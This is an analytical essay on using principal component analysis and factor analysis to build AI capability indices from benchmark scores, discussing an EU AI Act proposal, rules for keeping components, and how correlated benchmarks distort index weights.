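1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% does not count as having high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
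2. Run GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and compute the index. In the full proposal these include the two agentic benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in shortened versions.

The first stage would rule out 19 of the 33 models in the table after a single test. The second stage would rule out three more if models had to reach both of its minimum scores. All the models that match or exceed GPT-4o's index pass both stages, so in this table the shortcut saves work without changing the outcome.

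With stages, however, high scores on other benchmarks can no longer make up for a low score on MMLU-Pro, as they can in a weighted sum. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro is exempt however well it would have done on the rest. A faulty run can also lead to an exemption, so a regulator relying on DeepSeek-R1's failed MMLU-Pro run would have exempted one of the strongest models of its time.

A developer could also fail a test on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several defences against this. Developers would have to follow a fixed testing procedure and could not train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores. If the regulator got a much better result using the methods a developer claimed to have used, that result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also think a low public score would hurt a developer's reputation. That deterrent seems weaker for the staged version, where a model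 near the cut-off needs to lose only a few points on one benchmark.

The proposal includes a simpler index for a wide audience, which readers can understand without knowing about standard deviations. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights either from PCA or from the regulator's view of what matters. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the PCA weights are almost exactly 0.25 each in their example. With equal weights, GPT-4o's index is the plain average of its four scores, 0.64, and the same eight models score above it.

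The European proposal describes putting the four benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but they are already fractions in that range, so this step need not change them. Running PCA on the unchanged scores without standardising them gives uneven weights of 0.27, 0.17, 0.26 and 0.30. The nearly equal weights come from standardised PCA. A regulator who wanted equal weights would do better to set them directly.

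Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. New benchmarks would replace saturated ones, and the threshold would rise as the best models improve. This suits a legal category that covers only the most advanced models, but a forecaster needs the formula to stay fixed. To plot the index across an update, they would have to rescore older models with the new formula, which requires those models' results on the new benchmarks.

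### What the Commission has done since

The proposal is the opinion of its three authors, and the JRC's editors note that readers should not take the study's content or recommendations as the position of the Commission. The authors offer a way to measure high-impact capabilities but leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them is classed as one "with systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce those risks. *Article 51* of the Act, published on the European Commission's website, says that evaluators should judge these capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. In practice, the Act uses a shortcut and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵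 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

The Commission has kept that shortcut. Its guidelines of July 2025 let developers contest the presumption with evidence about what their model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The JRC published the PCA proposal and five other studies that October, and said their findings should inform future policy (JRC, 2025). But after the amendments of July 2026, Article 51 still has the 10²⁵ threshold and contains no PCA index or list of benchmarks. The Commission has the power to change the threshold and add benchmarks.

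Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Developers below it don't have to, unless the Commission itself designates their model. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

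A capability index could still be useful within these rules. A developer above the compute threshold could cite a low index as evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission could cite a high one to help justify designating a model below the threshold. The index may be needed more as training runs get larger and more models cross the threshold. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, up from a handful when the Act passed.

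How much a PCA index would add to a compute threshold is less certain. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that it can pick up differences that compute misses, such as the quality of the training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the main component PCA extracts from benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model scale. If that holds for the models a regulator cares about, the index and the compute threshold will mostly flag the same models, and the index will be worth adding only for those on which they disagree.

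## Deciding whether one component is enough

In the European example, PC1 accounts for 69% of the variance, so an index built from PC1 alone leaves out the other 31%. That does little harm if the remainder is mostly noise. But if some models are strong at coding and others at mathematics, the index hides the difference, and so does any forecast based on it.

### What the variance share means

Suppose every pair of dimensions has the same correlation, *r*. PC1 then gives all *p* dimensions equal weight. Its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, which contains a single 1 and *p* − 1 copies of *r*. Dividing by the total variance, *p*, gives the variance share:

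Share = (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

The four European benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.59. From this, the formula gives 69%, which matches PC1's actual share. For the twelve benchmarks that Zhu analysed, the average is 0.79 and the formula gives 81%, close to the actual 79.4%. (The percentages differ slightly because Zhu averaged rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models.) A high variance share therefore largely restates a high average correlation and is not evidence about why the dimensions correlate.

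When the correlations are uneven, the formula gives a minimum. Equal weights would produce exactly that share, and PC1 has the largest share of any weighted sum. Krakauer ran PCA on the same four benchmarks in four periods:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92% |
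| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

These samples are too small to establish a trend. But in the first three rows, the average correlation is enough to work out the share without running PCA.

The share of variance that PC1 explains also depends on the number of dimensions. With an average correlation of 0.5, it is 75% for two dimensions, 60% for five and 54% for twelve. Even with two unrelated dimensions, it is 50%. The number of dimensions matters less when correlations are high. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, PC1 explains 90% of the variance, and with twelve equally correlated benchmarks it would explain 89%.

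PC1 tends to explain a smaller share of the variance when each column measures something narrower, such as a single task rather than a whole benchmark, because success on one task depends on many incidental things that average out over a benchmark. *BenchScope* (2026) applies PCA to the individual tasks within a benchmark. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, PC1 explains only 16.5% of the variance, yet it still represents general programming ability.

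PC1 can explain a high share of the variance and still leave out a capability. If eleven dimensions all correlate with each other at 0.9 and a twelfth correlates with none of them, PC1 explains 83% of the variance, more than in Zhu's table, but the twelfth dimension has a weight of zero. A forecaster should therefore check both the overall share and each dimension's squared loading, which is the fraction of that dimension's variance that PC1 explains.

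### Rules for keeping components

The simplest rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. A standardised dimension has a variance of 1, so a component with a smaller eigenvalue carries less variance than a single dimension. But random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1, especially in a table with few models and many dimensions.

The rule also requires eigenvalues on the right scale. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.24 for the three models in his first period, which would pass. But three models can have at most two components with nonzero variance, so if PC1 explains 79% of the total variance of 4, the second component explains the other 21%, or about 0.83. The higher figure apparently comes from standardising with *n* and then computing the covariance with *n* − 1, which inflates the eigenvalues by 50% when *n* is three.

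Another approach is to draw a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst keeps the components before the point where the steep drop levels off. This works well when the plot has one sharp bend, but analysts can disagree about where a gradual curve levels off.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cut-off of one with a comparison against noise:

1. Generate many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the score table.
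2. Compute the eigenvalues of each random table.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, then of the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep the score table's components, starting with the first, until one fails to exceed its random counterpart.

In Zhu's table of 96 model configurations, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second is 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps one component, as do the eigenvalue rule and the scree plot.

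The components beyond PC1 may still contain signal. PC1 accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second component accounts for 37% of that remainder, a large share for one component out of eleven. The random tables used in parallel analysis have no dominant first component, which leaves far more variance for their second. Parallel analysis is therefore a strict test for a second component when the first is very large. Zhu also found that several factors can predict a missing benchmark score better than a single average can.

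With thousands of models, parallel analysis becomes much less strict, because the eigenvalues of random data are all close to 1 and a component can pass even if it is too small to matter to a forecast. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Parallel analysis kept five factors, although one of them held 72% of the variance that the tasks shared.

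### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Most studies that count capabilities use factor analysis, which also requires choosing how many factors to keep. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using the eigenvalue rule together with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Random data in a table of that shape would have a largest eigenvalue of about 3 and more than a dozen above one, so parallel analysis would have applied a stricter cutoff. When they refitted the data with six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. They describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and interpretability, and do not claim that it is the only correct number.

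The number of components worth keeping depends as much on the choice of tests as on the rule used to decide. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The scree plot suggested three or four factors. They chose three using the Hull method, which balances a statistical model's fit against its complexity, and a Bayesian analysis also supported three. The third factor is based mainly on four tests of how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text, so the scores would have shown little sign of it without those tests.

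In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, AI models tuned to follow instructions also tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). In a single index, these differences would have partly cancelled out. The evidence is weak, however, because the three-factor statistical model fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few AI models.

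In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. They concluded that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, and adapted three psychological tests to look for abilities that the benchmarks miss. Ten models' combined scores on these tests correlated strongly with their benchmark average (0.86), but their scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had almost no correlation with it (0.09). One factor may therefore be enough to summarise a leaderboard and still miss abilities that the leaderboard does not test.

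| Study | Models | Dimensions | Rule | Factors or components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above one, with 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |
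| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Eigenvalue above one | 1 |

The two rows for Zhu use the same scores. The Bayesian information criterion rewards better fit and penalises extra factors, but when one factor dominates the scores, it can still keep others that account for very little variance. The results from Zhu and from Haznitrama and colleagues are not fully independent, because both are based on data from Artificial Analysis.

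A general factor can also exist alongside narrower ones. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, using twelve tests chosen to represent four kinds of ability. They found a general factor and one narrower factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing, which suggests that an overall index is meaningful but incomplete.

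One check is to split the models into two random halves, run PCA on each and see which components appear in both. In *BenchScope*, only the first two components of BigCodeBench passed this kind of test. The components from the third onward depended on which models were in the sample, including the ninth, which seemed to separate web-scraping tasks neatly from data-analysis tasks. A plausible name for a component is therefore weak evidence that it is real.

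### What PC1 alone assumes

A forecaster who uses PC1 as the whole index relies on four assumptions:

- Scores on different dimensions are related in straight lines.
- The dimensions share one capability that matters for the forecast, and the rest can be ignored.
- A dimension that varies along with the others deserves more weight than one that doesn't.
- Scores contain no measurement error that needs separate treatment.

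A curved relation between scores on two tests can make one capability look like two. Suppose that five invented models score 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8% on an easy test, and 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% on a hard one. A single capability could produce both sets of scores, with the easy test approaching its ceiling as the hard one starts to rise. But the correlation between the tests is 0.74, and PC1 explains 87% of the variance. After the scores are converted to logits, the correlation is almost exactly 1. If a second component separates easy tests from hard ones, the forecaster should therefore check the scale before interpreting that component as a second capability.

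Whether one shared capability is enough depends on the forecast. An index that explains 80% of the variance may be good enough for ranking models overall but poor for predicting when AI will match people at visual puzzles. Variance also doesn't measure importance. If visual puzzles matter to the forecast, their low correlation with the other scores is a reason to forecast them separately.

### How factor analysis treats error

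The fourth assumption is the subject of Kearns's main objection. He writes that PCA "implicitly assumes that all variance is common variance". If a benchmark has an unusual answer format that trips up some models, PCA has no separate place for the resulting errors, so they can enter the component. Factor analysis splits each standardised score into two parts:

Score = loading × shared factor + part specific to the dimension

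Factor analysis estimates the variance specific to each dimension separately, so the loadings only have to explain the correlations between dimensions. If every pair of dimensions has the same correlation *r*, one factor accounts for exactly *r* of the total variance, while PC1 accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*p*, where *p* is the number of dimensions. The two shares are 79% and 81% for twelve dimensions with a correlation of 0.79, but 50% and 67% for three dimensions with a correlation of 0.5. The choice of method therefore matters most when the table has few dimensions and they correlate weakly.

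It can also change the weights. In the introduction's example, where hearing correlates only weakly with coding and mathematics, the two methods give these results, with factor scores estimated by the standard regression method:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by PC1 | 84% | 84% | 31% |
| Variance explained by one factor | 80% | 80% | 11% |
| Share of weight, PCA | 38% | 38% | 23% |
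| Share of weight, factor analysis | 48% | 48% | 4% |

Factor analysis gives hearing almost no weight in the index because hearing scores are a poor measure of whatever coding and mathematics have in common. That makes sense if the goal is to estimate the shared capability. But most of the variance specific to hearing could be real skill, which factor analysis cannot separate from measurement error when each model has only one score per dimension. Switching methods therefore does not help a forecaster who wants the index to cover hearing. Repeating the tests would help separate skill from error, because skill changes much less between runs.

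Kearns tested whether separating out the errors improves predictions. He removed one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the removed task's scores for the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the scores of the other 20%. His method, which combines factor analysis with model size, had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for PCA. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one task accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages.

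Maimon and colleagues report a clearer advantage. For 13 models, the average of their eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The equivalent PCA score had a correlation of 0.28. However, a plain average of the benchmark scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86. The comparison is also weak evidence about PC1 alone, because the PCA score combines several components.

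PCA is a reasonable choice for a table of many strongly correlated benchmarks, and factor analysis is an easy way to check the result. If a dimension's weight is much lower in the factor analysis than in PCA, as hearing's is here, PC1 may summarize that dimension poorly.

### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI's PCA of the data behind its Capabilities Index has a borderline second component. The first component explains about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of its total squared weight, with individual weights ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If the twelve shared that 80% equally, each would have a weight of 0.26, so the first component is fairly close to a plain average of standardised scores.

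Parallel analysis showed one large component, a second of borderline significance, and others consistent with noise. The second has positive weights on agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), which test office work and computer use. Its weights are negative on video understanding (−0.35), another visual test (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

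The pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding, which makes it more believable than the borderline test result alone. But Epoch AI filled gaps in its table from similar models, which can strengthen existing patterns. The component also describes models from 2024 and 2025, so later Claude models may not have the same profile.

Two models with the same PC1 score can therefore have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, cites this PCA when acknowledging that a single number cannot fully describe a model, but also reports that the number predicts most benchmark scores well. PC1 may be enough for a forecast of overall progress. Forecasters predicting when AI will handle office software should look at agentic scores separately, since a developer that specialises in agentic tasks could reach that point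 sooner than the overall index suggests.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If each category measured a distinct ability, benchmarks in the same category should correlate more strongly than benchmarks in different ones. But many of the correlations are calculated from few models, and the range of models tested on each benchmark affects the result.

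### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on many abilities at once.

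A single general ability and a set of overlapping skills can both produce strong positive correlations, and PCA cannot distinguish between them. Psychologists have argued over the same problem in people for more than a century. As Krakauer explains, correlated test scores do not establish that a single mental capacity causes the correlation. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise just because different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes. Suppose there is a large pool of unrelated, equally important skills, and each test draws on a random 79% of them. Any two tests would then have a correlation of about 0.79, and PC1 would explain about 81% of the variance in twelve tests. This is close to what Zhu found, although the pool contains no general ability.

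Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need it less if every improvement carried over to other tasks. But the spending also fits the deep world, because training on specialised tasks could improve performance elsewhere.

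A more direct test would be to give models an unusual task that developers have not trained them on, and see whether the scores follow the first component. Epoch AI points out that this is hard because outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make such failures look more common than they are.

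In the deep world, a trend in PC1 should extend to capabilities that nobody has measured, and a forecaster could learn a lot from a few good benchmarks. In the contingent world, the trend covers only the capabilities that developers are working on. Epoch AI expects broad progress to continue in the contingent world as long as growth and investment let developers keep paying for it. A forecaster would then need to extrapolate developers' spending and priorities along with the index, and would have no reason to expect a neglected capability to improve at the same rate.

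## How correlated dimensions distort the weights

When a score table contains several tests of nearly the same skill, an index with equal weights counts that skill several times. Weighting by the first principal component (PC1) makes this double counting worse, because a dimension gets more weight the more it correlates with the others. Many people mistakenly believe that PCA corrects the problem.

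PCA components are uncorrelated with each other, so PC2 does not repeat what is in PC1. This gives some basis to the belief that PCA weights correct for overlapping information, but it does not help a forecaster who uses PC1 alone, and PC1 is built from the overlap between dimensions. The belief has respectable sources, including the OECD handbook. *Weights*, a chapter from the online work on measuring inclusive growth, names double counting as a risk of equal weights and then chooses PCA.

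### Three dimensions and a near-copy

Suppose that A and B are two coding tests with a correlation of 0.9, and C is a memory test with a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. A and B are interchangeable, so the eigenvector must have the form (1, 1, *c*). The equation *Rv* = λ*v* then gives two conditions:

- For A and B: 1 + 0.9 + 0.3*c* = λ
- For C: 0.3 + 0.3 + *c* = λ*c*

Substituting the first into the second gives *c*² + 3*c* − 2 = 0. The positive solution is *c* = 0.56, and λ is 2.07. Dividing (1, 1, 0.56) by its sum gives weights of 39% for A, 39% for B and 22% for C. PC1 accounts for 2.07 of the 3 units of variance, or 69%.

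C loses weight because A and B gain a lot from their correlation of 0.9 with each other, while C gains little from its correlation of 0.3 with each of them.

We now add a near-copy of A, such as a new version of the same benchmark, that correlates at 0.9 with A and B and at 0.3 with C. The table shows how C's weight changes as we add more such coding tests.

| Coding tests | C's weight if all are equal | C's PCA weight | PC1's variance share |
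|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 22% | 69% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 7% | 79% |
| 10 | 9% | 4% | 84% |

Adding one near-copy of a test cuts C's weight from 22% to 13%, although the copy adds almost no new information. Equal weighting also double counts, but it leaves C with 25%. The variance share also rises, so a forecaster who judges the index by it would think the extra test had improved the index.

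The variant in the OECD's handbook, which keeps several components and weights groups of dimensions, gives C more weight. With two components, rotated by the usual method, C gets 35% of the weight before the near-copy is added and 26% after. Both figures are close to what equal weights give, so this method doesn't remove double counting either, because a group with more columns has more variance to explain and so gets more weight.

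### Stated and effective weights

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) shows that weights in an index of this kind can only be exchange rates between dimensions, so a weight of 22% does not mean that C is 22% of what matters. In the three-dimension example, a model that falls one standard deviation on A can make up the loss by gaining 1.8 standard deviations on C. This exchange rate does not directly measure how closely the finished index follows either dimension.

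A dimension's effective weight is its squared correlation with the index. For PC1, this equals the squared loading. Effective weights don't add up to 100% because correlated dimensions share variance.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: stated | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equal weights: effective | 81% | 81% | 43% |
| PCA: stated | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| PCA: effective | 89% | 89% | 28% |

Even with equal stated weights, the index follows A and B far more closely than C because A and B are correlated. PCA widens this gap because PC1 is the weighted sum with the largest possible total of effective weights. In this table, PC1 reaches that total by lowering C's effective weight by 15 percentage points and raising A's and B's by about 9 each.

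*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) illustrates the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally. The dean standardises the three scores and averages them. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the squared correlations with the average are 66% each for teaching and administration and 23% for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

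The same mismatch appears in published indices. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of staff to students had twice the stated weight of employers' opinions (20% against 10%) but less than half the effective weight (19% against 45%). In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of life expectancy's stated weight but nearly the same effective weight (77% against 80%). The indicators in that index all correlate strongly, so each produces roughly the same ranking of countries. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, where some parts correlate negatively, two parts with the same stated weight had effective weights of 48% and 2%.

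Like the components of the Human Development Index, the AI benchmarks in the table that Zhu analysed are strongly correlated, so moderate changes to the weights would barely change most models' ranks. Such changes start to matter when one capability is no longer correlated with the others.

The European Skills Index, which compares countries' skills systems, shows how PCA affects effective weights. It has three parts: skills development, skills activation (how well people move from education into work) and skills matching (how well their skills fit their jobs). Matching correlates least with the other two. Kovacic compares equal weights with PCA weights in *Weighting methods*, a set of 2021 training slides from the JRC.

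| | Development | Activation | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA weight | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Effective weight, equal weights | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Effective weight, PCA weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

The index already followed matching less than its other parts, and PCA cut matching's effective weight from 0.41 to 0.27. Kovacic points out that a poorly correlated indicator may be very important conceptually and deserve more weight.

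The effect on a final ranking can still be small. In another of his examples, an environmental score with four indicators, PCA weighted the least correlated one at 0.16 instead of 0.25. Countries moved by an average of 4.5 places on that score, but by only half a place on the full Social Progress Index, which includes it.

### Working backwards from the effective weights

A forecaster can also choose the effective weights first and calculate the stated weights that produce them. For equal effective weights on standardised scores, every dimension must have the same correlation with the index, so the stated weights must satisfy *Rw* = *k*, where *k* is the same number for every dimension. In the three-dimension example, stated weights of 26% each for A and B and 48% for C give all three an effective weight of 64%.

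Adding the near-copy of A only lowers C's weight from 48.1% to 47.5%, and the three coding tests split the rest. PCA moves the weights in the opposite direction, although many people expect it to correct for double counting in this way.

If weights are chosen so that each part's influence on the index matches a target, a test full of random noise would get a large weight, because it doesn't correlate with the other tests. Positive weights may also be unable to meet the targets. Paruolo and colleagues tried to match the stated importance of every part in five real indices, and in four of them at least one weight had to be negative. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where two parts with equal stated importance needed weights of 0.41 and 0.16.

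### Negative weights

PCA can also produce a negative weight. Suppose C has a correlation of −0.2 with both A and B. The eigenvector is then proportional to (1, 1, −0.41), and the weights are 63%, 63% and −26%. A model that improves by one standard deviation on C, with no change on A or B, falls by 0.26 on the index.

Negative correlations seem rare between current benchmarks. All of Zhu's pairs are positively correlated, as are all 15 pairs among the six benchmarks for which Krakauer reports correlations. Speed is a more likely source, because models that reason for longer tend to do better on hard problems but take more time. If C were a speed score, making a model faster without making it worse at coding would lower its index. Reversing the column wouldn't help, because it would then measure slowness, and PCA would give that a positive weight.

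In *Principal component analysis for constructing socioeconomic composite indicators*, Mazziotta and Pareto (2024) ran PCA on 15 health indicators for Italian regions, after reversing those for which lower values are better. Two of the reversed indicators, alcohol consumption and deaths from dementia and nervous system diseases, still got negative weights. Regions where people drink more also tend to have longer life expectancy (a correlation of 0.67), so the index rises with alcohol consumption.

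Correlated dimensions can distort the weights even when the first principal component (PC1) explains nearly all the variance. A simpler example combined GDP per capita and carbon emissions for seven world regions, with emissions reversed so that a higher score meant cleaner air. PC1 explained 97.7% of the variance, but it gave clean air a negative weight as large as GDP's positive one. The resulting index ranked North America first, although it had the highest emissions, and Sub-Saharan Africa last, although it had the lowest.

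### General ability or readiness for a job

Whether a low weight for C is a mistake depends on what the index is supposed to measure. In *Use and Misuse of PCA for Measuring Well-Being* (2019), Mazziotta and Pareto distinguish between two kinds of measurement:

- **Reflective:** one underlying quality causes all the scores, as intelligence affects every answer on an intelligence test. The tests are interchangeable, and a test that correlates weakly with the others is probably a poor measure of the quality.
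- **Formative:** the dimensions together make up the thing being measured, as health, income and safety make up a society's well-being. They don't have to correlate, and leaving one out changes what the index means.

PCA suits reflective measurement, and Mazziotta and Pareto advise against using it to build formative indices. They applied PCA to 12 well-being indicators for Italian regions. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance and correlated strongly with nine of the indicators, but it gave almost no weight to safety, which correlated only weakly with the rest. The component's correlation with GDP per capita was 0.92 in absolute value, although people build well-being indices largely to capture what GDP misses.

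AI forecasting uses both kinds of measurement. If one general ability drives all of a model's scores, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, an index of that ability is reflective, and C should get a low weight because it is a weak indicator of that ability. An index of how ready AI is to do a particular job is formative, because the job determines which capabilities count. Both forecasts can use the same score table, but the job-readiness forecast needs weights based on what the job requires.

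### The capability that holds automation back

Suppose a job involves reading clients' requests, writing code and remembering what the clients agreed to weeks ago. If AI systems already read requests and write code well but cannot remember anything from one week to the next, they cannot take over the job until their memory improves. Further progress in coding makes them more useful to the person doing the job but does not replace that person.

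A capability that lags behind the others is also likely to correlate weakly with them. When nearly all models fail a test, the small differences between their scores are mostly luck, so they shouldn't correlate with other scores. And if developers know how to improve coding and mathematics with every new generation but not memory, memory scores won't rise with the other scores. The conditions that make a capability a bottleneck therefore also tend to lower its PCA weight.

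The index may then fail to show when the bottleneck disappears. Suppose a breakthrough raises a model's memory score by two standard deviations and changes nothing else. With fixed weights that add to one, the index in the three-dimension example rises by 0.67 under equal weights and 0.44 under PCA weights. In the table with ten coding tests, it would rise by only 0.07 under PCA weights, which could lead a forecaster to expect a later date.

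The problem is hard to see in current leaderboards because few of their tests correlate weakly with the others. In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, each of the ten benchmarks had a loading above 0.76 on the single factor. The study's visual pattern puzzles, however, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. If a forecaster added the puzzles as an eleventh column, and the ten benchmarks all had correlations of 0.75 with each other, PCA would give the puzzles about 1% of the weight, compared with 9% under equal weights. The 0.09 comes from only ten models, so the true correlation could be quite different.

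When correlations are high and even, as in Zhu's table, PCA weights are close to equal, and the choice of tests causes more distortion than PCA does. The table includes two versions of Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model works in the command line, and two tests from the τ-Bench family, which measures how well a model uses tools to help customers. With equal weights, each pair would make up 17% of the index.

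Zhu also measured how much a single number misses, by predicting scores on each of the four economic benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks. For models left out of the fitting, a plain average explained 77% of the variance pooled across the four, and three factors explained 81%. That gain is modest, and with methods based on decision trees the average did better than the three factors, although those methods fitted the economic scores worse. A single number that explains 77% is good for ranking models, but a forecast about paid work may depend on the variance it leaves out.

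### When a low correlation means a bad test

A defender of PCA could reply that a weakly correlated test is often a noisy one, because random error lowers correlations. If only a quarter of the variance in C's scores reflects real differences between models, and the real correlation between memory and coding is 0.6, the measured correlation will be 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3. In that case, the lower weight PCA gives C would be correct, and raising it would add noise to the index.

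Krakauer's data may contain a case like this. He found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and took it as a sign that the two skills are nearly independent. In the European proposal's table of 33 models, the same two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.72. Some of Krakauer's correlations use as few as five models, too few to make a low figure trustworthy. The European figure is also doubtful, because one faulty model scored zero on both tests and may have inflated it. A forecaster who trusted either figure could give HumanEval far too little weight or too much.

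The reply is a good reason not to raise C's weight automatically, but it doesn't justify the weight PCA gives C, because PCA treats a noisy test the same way as an accurate test of a separate skill. Running the test twice helps to distinguish the two. In the noisy case above, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of about 0.25. If the correlation is 0.95 instead, the test measures something consistently, and its low correlation with coding is probably real, provided the table has enough models.

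A test can give consistent scores and still be irrelevant to the forecast. A test of how well models solve cryptic crosswords could be perfectly consistent, correlate little with any other test and have no bearing on office work. The forecaster has to judge a test's relevance from its tasks. An irrelevant test should be removed from the table, since even a small PCA weight would be too much.

### Grouping, removing and capping

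The simplest remedy for near-copies is to group similar tests before running PCA. The forecaster standardises the tests in a group, averages them into one column and standardises the result again. In the example with the near-copy, merging the two versions of A brings C's weight back from 13% to 22%. Merging all three coding tests leaves only two columns, which PCA weights equally whenever they correlate positively, so C gets 50%.

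That last result also shows that the weights depend heavily on how the tests are grouped. With two groups, PCA contributes nothing, and the forecaster in effect sets the weights by choosing the groups. With three or more, PCA still gives more weight to groups that resemble each other. In the introduction's example, hearing would get only 23% of the weight even if coding, mathematics and hearing were each the average of a dozen tests. Grouping stops extra tests of one skill from adding weight, but a distinct skill can still be underweighted.

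The forecaster should therefore group the tests by what they measure, before looking at the correlations. The OECD's handbook gives an example from an index of how ready businesses are for the internet. The share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The two shares could measure the same thing, or they could measure separate steps in adopting a technology and deserve separate weights. According to the handbook, statistics alone cannot settle such a question.

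A forecaster can also delete near-copies, but a fixed correlation cut-off works badly for AI benchmarks. The average correlation in Zhu's table is 0.79, so a rule that removed one test from every pair above 0.8 would probably discard tests of quite different skills. Better reasons to remove a test are that it shares most of its questions with another, or that it is an older version developers have stopped reporting. Otherwise, merging is usually better than deleting, because an average of two tests contains less random error than either test alone.

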